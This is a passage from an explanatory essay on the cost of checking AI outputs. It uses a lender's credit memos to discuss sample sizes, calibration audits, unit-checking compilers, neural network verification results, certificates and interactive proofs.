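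Instead of reading every memo, the analyst could read a random sample and draw conclusions about the rest. Suppose a fraction *p* of memos contain an error. The chance that *n* randomly chosen memos are all correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the analyst finds no errors, the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one at which a clean sample would turn up only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

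Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

In the earlier example, the analyst's check was worth doing only if more than about 3.3% of memos contained an error. The analyst must check about 90 memos and find no errors to show that the rate is below 3.3%, which takes 22.5 hours. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 memos without an error and 7,500 hours, or roughly four years of full-time work.

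A system that rarely makes errors can also fail such a test. If 1% of memos contain an error, a sample of 90 has a 60% chance of including at least one. The lender can allow for this by planning a larger sample, since finding only one error in about 140 memos supports the same 3.3% limit.

The calculation assumes that the analyst spots every error in the sample. If the analyst catches 80% of them, a clean sample must contain about 112 memos instead of 90. If the analyst catches 9%, the rate Huang and colleagues estimated for one clinician reading X-rays, the sample must contain about 1,000.

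The same shortage of errors makes the catch rate hard to measure. In Jarmak's example, 20 of 1,000 items are defective. A sample of 100 in the same proportions contains two defects, so missing one changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points. One remedy is to include extra defective and borderline items in the sample, then adjust the results for how common such items really are.

### Accuracy and calibration

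An analyst who knows that 1% of memos contain an error still doesn't know which ones to open. The lender might use the model's stated confidence to choose, for example by checking only memos below 95%. This is safe only if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 95% of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated. If a model is right 95% of the time but always states 99% confidence, it is accurate but badly calibrated.

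*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) calculates how many checked answers it takes to measure calibration. The usual method sorts answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right, and averages the gaps to get the expected calibration error.

Let *m* be the number of checked answers and ε the model's error rate. Let *L* be a limit on how sharply the gap between confidence and accuracy can change as confidence changes. With *B* bins, wide bins hide variation inside them, which can distort the result by up to *L*/*B*. Narrow bins contain few answers each, which adds noise of about √(ε*B*/*m*). Setting the two equal gives the best compromise, with an uncertainty of about

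(*L*ε/*m*)^(1/3)

Wang proves that no method using randomly chosen answers can do much better in the worst case. The uncertainty shrinks with the cube root of the number of checked answers, so halving it takes eight times as many, compared with four times as many when estimating accuracy.

On MMLU, a test of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, Wang calculates that two models with an error rate of about 16% must differ in accuracy by roughly 0.006 before the difference can be distinguished from noise. For calibration, the paper's main text gives a limit of 0.028 with *L* = 1.4, but the formula and one of the paper's tables give 0.025. These limits are rough because the theorem leaves a constant undetermined and Wang sets it to 1.

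In the formula, a lower error rate makes the uncertainty smaller, so a better model is easier to measure to any fixed precision. Wang's summary, that better models are harder to audit, applies when the auditor wants precision in proportion to the error rate. For a model that is wrong 1% of the time, a calibration estimate accurate to within three percentage points is of little use. Matching the precision to the error rate takes about *L*/ε² checked answers.

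Detecting that a model is miscalibrated takes far fewer checked answers. Wang finds a threshold where *m* × ε, the number of answers checked times the error rate, is about 1, so the sample should contain about one error. Below it, an overconfident model and a well-calibrated one will usually both produce a sample with no errors, and an auditor can't tell them apart. Suppose a model states 99% confidence but is right only 98% of the time. In 100 answers it makes about two errors where a calibrated model would make one, a difference that could easily be luck. An auditor would want several times as many answers as the threshold suggests.

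| Error rate | Clean sample to show the rate is no higher | Threshold for detecting miscalibration of the same size | Answers to measure calibration that precisely (*L* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 90 | About 30 | About 900 |
| 1% | 300 | About 100 | About 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | About 1,000 | About 1,000,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | About 10,000 | About 100,000,000 |

The last column assumes that the auditor checks answers at random. Wang shows that if the auditor can instead choose answers based on the model's confidence, the uncertainty falls to about √(ε/*m*) and no longer depends on *L*. The auditor uses half the checks to find the confidence levels where the model is clearly overconfident or underconfident, and the other half to measure how far off it is at those levels. Measuring calibration then takes about as many checks as detecting a problem, so at a 1% error rate the number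 needed falls from around 10,000 to roughly 100.

Wang tested this on MMLU with three models whose estimated values of *L* ranged from 1.41 to 2.45. With 2,000 chosen questions per model, the errors in the calibration estimates were 0.008 to 0.009. MMLU comes with an answer key, so Wang could choose questions at no cost. A lender could similarly have the model draft thousands of memos cheaply and ask the analyst to check only those at the most informative confidence levels. The analyst would still have to supply the correct answers, and another model can't fully replace the analyst, for reasons explained in "Using another model as the checker".

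Choosing the sample also makes subgroups easier to check. If 5% of the lender's borrowers are shipping companies, a random sample has to contain about 1,800 memos to include 90 on shipping. If the lender can pick memos by industry, 90 are enough.

Wang argues that this problem makes some regulatory audits infeasible, but the illustrative example overstates how many labels are needed. In the example, which is based on the EU's AI Act, an auditor checks a medical imaging system's calibration for ten groups of patients, the smallest making up 5% of the total. Wang calculates that this would take 1.25 million labelled images, more than the roughly 707,000 in three large public collections of chest X-rays combined. The 1.25 million figure counts a separate sample for each group. One random sample of 125,000 would include enough patients from every group, and the collections are large enough for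 that. Choosing images by confidence would reduce the number further.

### Longer chains of steps

Even a credit memo takes several steps, and an AI agent working on a larger task may take hundreds. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent and uncorrected, a ten-step task has a 90% chance of being entirely right, and a fifty-step task has a 61% chance. If reviewers send back every failed attempt and check the next one, a fifty-step task takes an average of 1.65 reviews per acceptable result. Each review probably takes longer too, because there is more to check.

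Measuring the final error rate takes the same number of samples however long the chain is. If 90 memos contain no errors, the analyst can conclude that fewer than 3.3% of memos do, whether the system took one step or fifty. Checking the intermediate steps takes more work, but only in proportion to their number. Checking all ten steps behind each of 90 memos takes 900 small checks, and finding no errors supports the same 3.3% limit for the whole chain. The work grows faster if every step needs its own certificate, for example because other systems will reuse that step. Each of the ten steps may then fail only about 0.33% of the time, and showing this takes about 890 clean samples per step.

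Wang claims that the number of checked answers needed to measure calibration grows exponentially with the number of steps. In the worst case, the *L* values of the steps multiply together. If *L* = 2 for every step, a ten-step agent would need 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many checked answers as a single step.

But the proof shows only that *L* for a whole pipeline is at most roughly the product of the values for its parts, which doesn't mean the cost must be high. A real pipeline may stay far below this limit, for instance because a later step corrects earlier mistakes. And since *L* drops out when the auditor chooses which answers to check, Wang's own result suggests that the exponential growth would then disappear too.

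Wang also tested a real two-stage pipeline, Llama-3.1-405B followed by Qwen3-Next-80B, on MMLU questions. Its estimated *L* was 3.05, compared with 1.41 for Llama alone. If these estimates are accurate, the pipeline needs 2.16 times as many checked answers as Llama alone. However, the 95% interval for Llama runs from 1.13 to 3.02, almost reaching the pipeline's estimate. The estimate for Qwen alone is 2.45, with an interval from 1.70 to 4.85, which includes 3.05. The increase may therefore come largely from adding a model with a higher *L*, or from noise.

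In simulated pipelines of up to five stages, the number of answers required grew by a factor of 1.73 per stage. This growth is exponential, but it follows from how Wang set up the simulation. Two stages are too few to show whether real systems grow the same way.

### When a check expires

A clean sample of 90 memos is evidence only about the model that wrote them and the kind of borrower they covered. If the provider replaces the model, the lender no longer knows the error rate, even if the new model is better on average. If the provider releases a new version every month and the lender repeats the test each time, the lender would spend 270 hours a year checking samples.

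Public benchmark scores are a poor substitute for repeating the test. Wang calculates that two models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, must differ by about 7 percentage points before the gap stands out from noise. None of the three pairs of older models that Wang compared on it had a gap that stood out. Jarmak recommends comparing systems item by item, which reduces the noise because both answer the same questions. The lender could run the old and new versions on the same filings and have the analyst look only at the memos whose figures or recommendations differ. That would show whether the new version is better or worse, but it would miss errors that both versions make.

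Inputs can also change while the model stays the same, for example when interest rates rise, companies adopt new accounting rules, or the lender starts serving a different industry. The lender may not know when these changes have made an old sample unrepresentative. Under Wang's formula, a calibration measurement with tolerance δ remains valid for δ/λ months if the calibration error can drift by at most λ a month.

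For medical AI, Wang assumes a drift of 0.01 a month and a tolerance of 0.02, so a check stays valid for two months. Keeping it current takes about 3,100 labelled cases a month if the error rate is 5%. For financial trading, Wang assumes a drift of 0.1 a week and a tolerance of 0.01, so a check stays valid for 17 hours, and the same formula implies about 500,000 labelled cases a week. Wang didn't measure these drift rates, so the lifetimes are only illustrations. Under the formula, halving the tolerance means that each check needs eight times as many cases and expires twice as fast, so keeping it current takes sixteen times as many cases.

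A lender that doesn't know its drift rate can keep checking a small random share of memos all year. Suppose the analyst checks a fraction *f* of them and recognises every error in those memos. Each faulty memo then has a chance *f* of being checked, so on average the system produces 1/*f* faulty memos up to and including the first one the analyst finds. At 10% that is 10 faulty memos, however common errors are, though it takes longer to reach that number when errors are rare. If output grows tenfold and the analyst still checks the same number of memos, the share falls to 1% and the average rises to 100.

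### When sampling saves work

As volume grows, reviewing every memo costs more in total, but the cost per memo stays the same apart from delays when reviewers are near capacity. Longer chains of steps make each memo more expensive to check. Establishing an error rate costs more when errors are rarer or changes are frequent, but the lender can spread that cost over every memo the result covers.

This is why sampling can make the cost grow more slowly than output. The table assumes that the lender gets a new model every month, checks 90 memos each time, finds no errors, and spends 15 minutes on each memo.

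| Memos a year | Full review | Sampling | Sampling time per memo produced | Faulty memos a year, if 3.3% contain an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 500 h | 270 h | 8.1 min | 66 |
| 10,000 | 2,500 h | 270 h | 1.6 min | 330 |
| 100,000 | 25,000 h | 270 h | 0.16 min | 3,300 |

Below 1,080 memos a year, the twelve samples would include every memo, so sampling would save nothing. If the lender wanted to rule out an error rate above 1 in 10,000 for each version, that threshold would rise to 360,000 memos a year. Sampling therefore helps least when volumes are low and mistakes are very expensive, as in large corporate loans.

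The last column shows what the lender gives up. A sample measures the error rate but corrects only the memos in it, so the number of faulty memos still grows with output. If the lender can accept a fixed rate of errors, the sample can stay the same size as output grows. But the lender may be able to accept only a fixed number of faulty memos, say 30 a year. At 1,000 memos a year, that allows an error rate of 3%, which takes a sample of 100 with no faulty memos to establish. At 100,000 memos, it allows 0.03%, which takes a sample of 10,000. Both samples are a tenth of the year's output, so if a new model arrived every month and each needed its own sample, the twelve samples would add up to more memos than the lender produces.

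## Guarantees established before the system runs

A system is correct by construction if its design guarantees a property of every output before it runs. Nobody then has to sample outputs for that property, and producing ten times as many memos adds no checking. The first version of Haynes's *Decidable By Construction*, dated 26 March 2026, makes the clearest case for building AI this way. It argues that developers waste effort by building a model first and correcting it afterwards, because a compiler could establish the important properties before training starts. Correctness would then come from "principled design, as opposed to brute force calculation and post-hoc interventions".

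### How a compiler checks units

The paper's clearest example is physical units. Many compilers include a type checker, which works out what kind of value each expression has and rejects invalid combinations, such as a date added to a price, before the program runs. To check units in the same way, the compiler represents each unit as a list of the whole-number powers of its base units.

| Quantity | Unit | Kilograms | Metres | Seconds |
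|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | kg | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Velocity | m/s | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Acceleration | m/s² | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| Force | newton | 1 | 1 | −2 |

Multiplying two quantities adds their lists, and dividing them subtracts one list from the other. A program may add or subtract two quantities only if their lists are identical.

Under Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration. To train a model to follow this law, developers can penalise it whenever force minus mass times acceleration is far from zero. A compiler that tracks units can check this expression before the program runs by listing each quantity's powers of kilograms, metres and seconds. The list for mass times acceleration is (1, 0, 0) + (0, 1, −2) = (1, 1, −2), which matches force, so the expression passes. If a programmer types velocity instead of acceleration, the list is (1, 1, −1), and the compiler rejects the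 program because the powers of seconds differ. Most machine-learning software treats these quantities as plain numbers, so the mistaken version would run and the model would train on it.

Linear algebra becomes useful when the programmer hasn't stated every unit. Suppose a program subtracts *k* times velocity from a force, and nobody has said what *k* measures. Its list must satisfy

(*a*, *b*, *c*) + (0, 1, −1) = (1, 1, −2)

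so *k* is (1, 0, −1), or kilograms per second, which is the right unit for a drag coefficient. A large program produces many such equations. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, either solves them together or shows that they conflict. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of unknowns. If the equations leave a unit open, the method keeps it open, so a function that doubles its input works for both metres and dollars.

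The units also stay consistent during training. Training uses derivatives to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The derivative of a force with respect to a velocity has the unit of force divided by the unit of velocity, which is found by another subtraction of lists.

This method is well established for units of measure. Haynes builds on Andrew Kennedy's work, in which the compiler checks units and then discards them, so the check requires no computation while the program runs. Haynes proposes keeping the units through the later stages of compilation and checking other properties of AI models in a similar way.

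### From units to a claim about cost

Haynes argues that the properties that determine whether an AI model is correct are structural, meaning that they follow from how engineers put the model together. On this argument, a compiler can decide these properties in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, and the running system then doesn't have to enforce them. Haynes concludes that the work of verification, which used to grow with deployments × layers × requests, becomes constant for each deployment.

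Checks at design time could replace a very large number of corrections at run time. If a company has ten deployments of a 50-layer model, each handling a million requests, and the system corrects every layer on every request, then ten checks at design time would replace 500 million corrections.

The argument depends on which properties count as governing correctness. Haynes lists four: consistent units, consistent use of grades (labels in a kind of algebra used for geometry), how long each piece of data must stay in memory, and whether the number format suits the values and the hardware. These matter a great deal in scientific software, but an analyst reviewing a credit memo spends little or no time on them.

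### Wrong answers with the right units

Force minus *twice* mass times acceleration also passes the check, because the 2 is a pure number, with the list (0, 0, 0), and leaves the units unchanged. Force *plus* mass times acceleration passes too. The compiler can't detect a wrong constant or a wrong sign, and either would train the model on false physics.

In the lender's system, unit checking would catch some mistakes. Debt is in dollars and earnings are in dollars per year, so debt divided by earnings is in years, and the lender's limit is 3.5 years. If a programmer divides earnings by debt instead, the result is in "per year" and the compiler rejects it. Without that check, the borrower's ratio would come out at 0.33 instead of 3.0, and almost any borrower would seem to be under the limit. But unit checking would not catch a memo that gives the debt as $80 million instead of $90 million,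 because the resulting ratio of 2.7 is still in years.

A compiler can only partly stop a program from confusing thousands with millions, the error that passed three kinds of check earlier. It can treat a thousand dollars and a million dollars as different units and require a conversion, but a person or another program still has to attach the unit when the figure enters the program. If a language model reads the filing and reports "90, in millions", the unit is no more reliable than the number. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after one program wrote thruster data in pound-force seconds and another read the numbers as newton-seconds. The data passed between them in a file, so the mismatch could have occurred even if each program used units consistently.

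In Haynes's design, the compiler runs the check before training starts, when the model's weights are still arbitrary. Anything it establishes at that point is equally true of the untrained model, whose answers are useless, so the check can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The guarantee survives training because it doesn't depend on anything the model learns.

Haynes uses a financial example to show that the principle works outside physics. In it, a program that should divide an investment's return by its volatility, a measure of how much the return varies, multiplies them instead. According to the paper, the ratio has no unit but the product has units of currency squared divided by time, so the compiler rejects the product.

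Investors usually state return and volatility as percentages. With a return of 8% and a volatility of 16%, the ratio is 0.5 and the product is 0.0128. Both results are pure numbers, so both pass the check.

The units in the example are also inconsistent. If the ratio has no unit, return and volatility must have the same unit, and their product must have the square of that unit. Squaring a unit doubles its powers, so whole-number powers become even. But currency squared divided by time contains time to the power −1, which is odd.

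An engineer could repair the example by including time in the units. An annual return is a rate per year, while volatility typically grows with the square root of time, so its unit is "per square root of a year". The ratio and the product then have different units, and the compiler can reject the wrong one. This works only because somebody who already understands the formula has chosen units that expose the mistake.

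### What the sixth version says

The March version reports no cost measurements. It calls the cost of checking at design time negligible and says that the implementation is still in development, so descriptions of what the system does are statements of "design intent". The sixth version, dated 15 October 2026, makes narrower claims.

| Subject | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Properties covered by the main result | Units, grades, memory lifetimes and number formats | Units; the other properties need their own rules |
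| Forcing outputs into a permitted range | An overhead that the design eliminates | Still necessary unless a proof shows that every output is already in range |
| Data arriving from outside | Not counted as a cost | Needs validation while the system runs |
| Changes to the system | The new configuration must pass the check before use | Re-checking counts as part of the cost |

The October version includes a table of methods with a column headed "Costs that remain". For type checking, the column lists solving the equations, confirming that later stages of compilation preserve the result, and validating data that enters the running system.

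The second row matters most for the lender. Projection is one way to force an output into a permitted range, by replacing it with the nearest permitted value. Haynes said in October that checking units can confirm that such a calculation makes sense, but that removing the calculation requires a separate proof that no output falls outside the range. For example, knowing that a ratio is in years doesn't show that it is below 3.5.

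The October version also describes a check that eliminates one type of error. If a program adds *N* whole numbers, none larger than *B* in size, no partial total can exceed *N* × *B* in size. If the computer's format can hold numbers up to *K* in size, then *N* × *B* ≤ *K* rules out overflow for every possible set of inputs, in any order. Suppose the lender's program adds up to 1,000 amounts of at most a trillion dollars each, counted in cents. The total can't exceed 10¹⁷, and a standard 64-bit integer holds about 9 × 10¹⁸, so nobody has to check those totals for overflow. But the running program has to refuse a 1,001st amount or any amount above a trillion dollars, so each memo still needs a tiny check.

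The revised account therefore implies two recurring costs instead of a constant one, as in the first version. One grows with the number of changes to the system and the other with the number of requests. Both may be very small, and Haynes describes how an evaluation could measure them. The October version also states premise 4 of the elimination argument almost exactly: "The proof must survive changes to code, context and representation."

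### Rice's theorem and how engineers get round it

A common objection to such guarantees comes from the theory of computing. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given behaviour, unless all programs have that behaviour or none do.

No checker can always determine whether a program will ever print a ratio above 3.5, because it could then be used to determine whether any program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. For any program *Q*, someone could write a new program that runs *Q* silently and then prints "4.0". The new program prints a ratio above 3.5 only if *Q* finishes, so checking the new program would show whether *Q* finishes.

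The theorem rules out a checker that works for every program, but engineers can restrict the programs they accept. Haynes does this with a language that allows only constraints the method can solve, and describes the design as one that "enforces" decidability. As a result, the language can't express many of the properties people care about. The restriction therefore lets a compiler decide structural properties quickly, which is the second step of the argument, but it weakens the first step, that those properties govern correctness.

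A single pass through an ordinary neural network is also a restricted kind of program. It performs a fixed sequence of calculations and then stops, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. In principle, someone could check it by trying every input the computer can represent. An AI agent that writes and runs its own code is a general program, unless engineers limit its steps and memory.

The other way around the theorem is to require a proof with each program. The checker then only has to confirm that the proof is valid, and it rejects any program without one. It will reject some good programs because nobody has found a proof, much as Leroy's validator must reject correct compiler output that it can't show to be correct. Language models have made proofs easier to find. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) explains that they suit this work because a proof assistant rejects incorrect proofs,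 so nobody has to trust the models' suggestions. It also notes that the work takes a lot of computing and access to the best models. "Machine-checked proofs and the statements people must still read" covers such proofs in detail.

### Proving things about a trained network

Unit checks cover only what is true of every possible set of weights, so a stronger guarantee has to take the trained weights into account, as neural network verification does. Engineers state a range of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and a tool either proves that the condition holds for every input in the range or finds an input that breaks it.

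The main method calculates how large or small each value inside the network can become. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on a positive number unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Suppose an input *x* lies between −1 and 1, and a tiny network computes

*y* = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*)

Each term lies between 0 and 1, so adding the upper bounds shows only that *y* is at most 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms can't both be positive. The tool can find this by splitting the range of *x* at zero. The first term is 0 when *x* is negative and the second is 0 when *x* is positive, so *y* is at most 1 in both halves. With *n* such units there may be up to 2ⁿ combinations, so the tools rely on tight bounds to make most of the splits unnecessary.

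Guy Katz and colleagues showed in *Reluplex* (2017) that this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks. No known method solves any NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. The best-known example is Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether variables can be set to true or false so that every clause in a list contains at least one true statement.

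Such a puzzle can be turned into a network. One ReLU for each clause can output 1 when the clause fails, and two more for each variable can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when some input produces no failures. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 100 networks built this way, with up to 100 variables each. Four tools solved all of them, within a time limit that averaged about 100 seconds per puzzle. NP-completeness means that some cases may be infeasible to solve, but it doesn't show that these include the cases engineers care about.

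The competition gives a good indication of what current tools can handle. These are some of the results for the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. A case counts as solved if the tool proved the condition or found an input that violates it.

| Type of network | Parameters | Input values that can vary | Cases solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision advice for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
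| Large image classifier | 138 million | Up to 150,528 | 18 of 18 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |

Tools for checking the aircraft networks have improved since *Reluplex*, which used those networks as its test case. Its checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools each solved all 186 cases, with a limit of about two minutes per case.

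The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. The tool did worst on the vision transformers, which have far fewer parameters than the large image classifier. Transformers contain more complicated operations than ReLU networks, and the α,β-CROWN team, which designed this set of cases, had left out cases that a simpler method could easily prove. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases. But few of them have a known violation, so the set is poor at exposing a tool that wrongly declares a network safe, and ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

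Language models are also transformers, but Llama-3.1-405B, which Wang used in the pipeline test, has more than five million times as many parameters as either of these vision transformers. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that verification has progressed significantly for simpler kinds of network, but that adapting methods for estimating rare failures to language models remains an open challenge. It proposes a way to bound the probability of a harmful output, though even a sound bound would leave some harmful outputs possible.

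The properties that tools can prove are also limited. For image classifiers, tools usually prove that small changes to one picture wouldn't change the classifier's answer. This guarantee covers only that picture and its close variants, so each new picture requires another run of the tool. The guarantee can also hold when the classifier's answer is wrong.

Ladner and colleagues report results for networks specially trained to make such proofs easier. One classified 83.5% of a set of small test images correctly. For 66.0% of all the images, the tool could prove that the answer was both correct and stable when each colour value changed by up to 2/255 of its full range. It reached its time limit of 1,000 seconds per image on another 6.6%. A company that relied only on certified answers would need another way to handle about a third of the images. In real use nobody would have the correct labels,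 so the tool could prove only that an answer was stable.

The sentence classifiers come closest to the lender's problem. One recognises when someone is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions. The researchers reworded each sentence in several ways, used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the lists. The tool then had to show that the classifier gave the right answer for every point in the box. It succeeded in 418 cases and found a counterexample in the other 662.

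Even the 418 successes don't directly cover wording that falls outside the box, and a sentence with a different meaning might fall inside it. The proof covers a small classifier that works on numbers, but not the much larger model that turns sentences into those numbers. Nobody has specified a box of inputs and a condition on outputs that together define what it means for a whole credit memo to be right.

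The tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect answer by the winner and 94 by NeuralSAT, which came fourth, although that count includes answers that lacked a valid counterexample. Rounding can also cause errors, because many tools base their analysis on exact numbers while computers round them, so a result very close to a limit can fall on either side of it. The organisers want tools to eventually supply a proof whenever they report that a property is true, so that a simpler program can check it.

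Building the tools, at least, has become much easier. Two people had an AI coding agent write Vibecheck over two months, and the tool came second with no incorrect answers.

### Guarantees about the world

A proof about a network concerns the numbers that go in and the numbers that come out. People usually want to know what will happen as a result, such as whether two aircraft will collide or a borrower will repay. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed a general approach to this in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

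- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which says which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

Some of the competition's test cases are small examples of the same idea. In one set, the tools had to prove that a controller keeps a small drone stable. The world model was a neural network trained to approximate how a drone moves. In another, a controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway using camera images, and an image generator stands in for the camera and the view outside. α,β-CROWN solved all 80 cases in the first set and all 60 in the second. Anyone who wants to fly the drone still has to check how closely the network matches a real drone, and the taxiway result covers only scenes that the generator can produce.

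Critics think this gap will be very hard to close outside simple settings. Andrew Dickson (2024) argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that strong proofs about AI systems in the physical world are out of reach, and that we can expect at best guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. A proof about the real world needs an accurate model and accurate measurements of the starting conditions, and nobody has either for something as complicated as a human body. Supporters of verification had recognised the difficulty by 2016, when *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* listed modelling the environment as the first of its challenges.

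Supporters reply that a world model can allow for a wide range of possibilities instead of predicting exactly what will happen. A proof that covers the whole range holds if reality stays within it. A drone's model could include any wind up to 40 kilometres an hour, for example. Engineers design bridges similarly, with margins for loads they can't predict. The drone can also measure the wind and land if it gets too strong, but that reintroduces a check while the system runs, a subject covered in "Confining a model within fixed rules and permissions".

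This reply works best where the physics is well understood and engineers can leave generous margins. Lending has neither advantage. A lender whose model allowed for every plausible recession might not be able to approve any loans, and a narrower model needs evidence. To show that fewer than 2% of borrowers within its debt limit will default, the lender would need about 150 loans to run their full term without a single default, by the same calculation as for faulty memos. That number is enough only if defaults are independent. A recession can ruin many borrowers at once, so the lender would need more loans, preferably from several economic periods. A verifier might prove in seconds that a recommendation follows from the lender's model of defaults, but collecting the evidence for that model would take years, and the economy could change in the meantime.

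## Answers that are cheaper to check than to find

Engineers can also let a system produce any answer, as long as wrong answers fail a check that takes almost no effort. This works for problems whose answers are much easier to check than to find.

Suppose someone wants two smaller whole numbers that multiply to give 8051. The obvious method is to divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and each later prime, which succeeds on the 23rd attempt, with 83. Anyone who already has the answer, 83 × 97, can check it with one multiplication. The gap between finding and checking widens as numbers grow. Adding two digits means trying divisors up to ten times as large, but makes the multiplication only slightly longer. Quicker methods of finding factors exist, but the work they require still grows much faster than the work of multiplying.

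The pair 83 and 97 is a certificate for the claim that 8051 is not prime. The checker doesn't need to know how someone found the pair, or to trust that person.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) compares checking a certificate to reading a proof in a book, with no chance to ask the author questions. Boolean satisfiability, the puzzle from the previous section, is in NP because a list of true and false values can show that a solution exists. The definition doesn't require certificates for "no" answers, so an unsolvable puzzle may not have a short one. It also doesn't limit how hard certificates are to find. Most researchers believe that some problems in NP can't be solved quickly, but nobody has proved it.

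### Evidence from an untrusted producer

Programmers can make it a rule that a program returns a certificate with each answer. A program built this way is called a certifying algorithm, and *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes the approach at length. A separate checker reads the input, the answer and the certificate, then accepts or rejects the answer.

Suppose a lender wants to split its credit officers into two committees so that no two relatives serve together. An ordinary program would report only whether this is possible, and the lender would have to trust it. A certifying program that answers "yes" also returns the two lists of names, which anyone can check against the list of relatives. If it answers "no", it returns a ring of relatives with an odd number of members, such as Ann, Ben and Carla, each related to the other two. Ann and Ben must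 serve on different committees, so Carla can't join either one. The lender can check this without knowing the theorem that such a ring exists whenever the split is impossible.

The guarantee depends only on the checker, however complicated the program is. Proving most real programs correct is impractical, as the Max Planck Institute for Informatics' *How to Trust the Output of Your Program* explains, but checkers are often short enough for people to prove correct. A rejection doesn't show that the answer is wrong, since the error may be only in the certificate.

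McConnell and colleagues knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms in 2010. They also showed that any deterministic program can produce weaker certificates with little loss of speed. But that construction is artificial, and it requires a formal proof that the program is correct, which people usually lack. Finding a natural certificate for a new problem still takes ingenuity.

Proof-carrying code applies the same rule to software from untrusted suppliers. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) considered an operating system that has to run outside code in its kernel. The system publishes a safety policy, and the supplier does the hard work of producing a formal proof that the code obeys it. In tests on small programs that filter network traffic, checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, once per program. The filters then ran without any safety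 checks, faster than filters made safe in other ways. The proof covered only the safety policy, so a filter that safely discarded the wrong traffic would pass.

A language model suits the role of the untrusted producer. In *Automation and Validation*, the mathematician John Cook writes that an AI that is right 90% of the time can be very valuable if people can identify the other 10%. Cook distinguishes certificates from consistency checks, which a correct answer must pass but a wrong one may pass too. For example, assets must equal liabilities plus equity, but the two sides would still balance after the earlier mix-up of thousands and millions.

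### Random questions

Some claims that have no known short certificate can still be confirmed through an *interactive proof*, in which the checker can ask questions rather than only read a fixed document.

Suppose Ann says that two pens are different colours, and Ben, who is colour-blind, wants to check. Ben holds the pens behind his back, flips a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Ann whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, Ann gets it right every time. If the pens are identical, Ann can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million, so 20 correct answers let Ben confirm a difference he can't see.

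Computer scientists call the party making the claim the prover and the party checking it the verifier. They require two properties of a proof system. *Completeness* means an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true claim. *Soundness* means no prover, however powerful or dishonest, can convince the verifier of a false claim except with small probability.

The questions have to be unpredictable. *iSMC* (2026), a paper on software that checks designs for errors, points out that interaction adds power only when the verifier makes random choices. If Ann could predict every coin flip, she could write out her answers in advance, and they would prove nothing about the pens. Adi Shamir proved in the early 1990s that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These proofs cover the "no" answers to problems in NP, although the prover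 may need an enormous amount of computing power.

In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) treat a person as the verifier and a language model as the prover. In one of their examples, an organiser checks a conference schedule that has to meet *J* requirements. If the schedule breaks at least one, checking a requirement chosen at random finds a violation with probability at least 1/*J*.

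Random checks offer weak protection when only one claim is wrong. If one of a memo's 54 claims is false, checking a random claim finds it 1.9% of the time, and the analyst would have to check 52 of them for a 95% chance. Zhang and colleagues also allow for mistakes by the person checking. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also makes a true one more likely to be rejected. If the analyst wrongly faults a sound claim 2% of the time, and one failure is enough to reject the memo, a flawless memo has only a 35% chance of passing 52 checks.

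Mathematical problems allow much better random questions. Suppose a prover multiplies two tables of numbers, *A* and *B*, each with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and claims that the product is *C*. If one of the million entries in *C* is wrong, looking at a random entry almost never finds it. Freivalds' check, which Zhang and colleagues also discuss, picks a random list *r* of 1,000 zeros and ones and tests whether

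*A* × (*B* × *r*) = *C* × *r*

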